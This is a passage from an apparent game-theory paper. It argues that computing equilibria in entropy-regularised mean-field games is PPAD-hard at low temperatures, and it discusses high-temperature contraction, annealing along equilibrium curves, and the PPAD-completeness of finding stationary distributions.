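The bias bound carries the hardness over to regularised games. Suppose a method finds a policy from which no agent can gain more than $\delta$ in regularised reward. In the original game, its exploitability is at most $\delta+\alpha T\log n$. For two time steps, set

$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{4|S|\log n},\qquad\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{2|S|}.$$

The sum is then $\varepsilon/|S|$, the tolerance in the theorem. A fast method for the regularised game at this temperature would solve every problem in PPAD. The temperature isn't extreme, since $1/\alpha$ grows only slightly faster than the number of states. So unless PPAD equals P, no general method runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\delta$.

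In the same class of games, equilibria are easy to compute at high temperatures. In a mean-field game made from a two-player game, the composed map is a contraction for $\alpha>\tfrac14$, however many strategies there are, and a few rounds of iteration come close to the equilibrium. The theorems don't settle what happens at a fixed temperature below $\tfrac14$. The bias bound contains $\log n$, so at a fixed temperature it becomes uninformative once the number of actions is large.

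One can solve the game at a high temperature and then lower the temperature gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This works well when the equilibrium changes smoothly all the way down. But the curve of equilibria can turn back towards higher temperatures, and the solution being followed then disappears when the temperature falls further. One can follow the curve around such turns, but on some games this must take more than polynomially many steps to reach the temperature given above, again unless PPAD equals P.

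Even a high temperature may not make stationary games easier to solve. Yardim and colleagues show that if transitions depend on the population, finding an approximately stationary distribution for a given policy is already PPAD-complete. In their construction, the population shares in different states act as the values in a circuit, and a distribution is stationary only if these values are consistent with each other. Since the policy is given, changing the temperature does not make this problem easier or harder.
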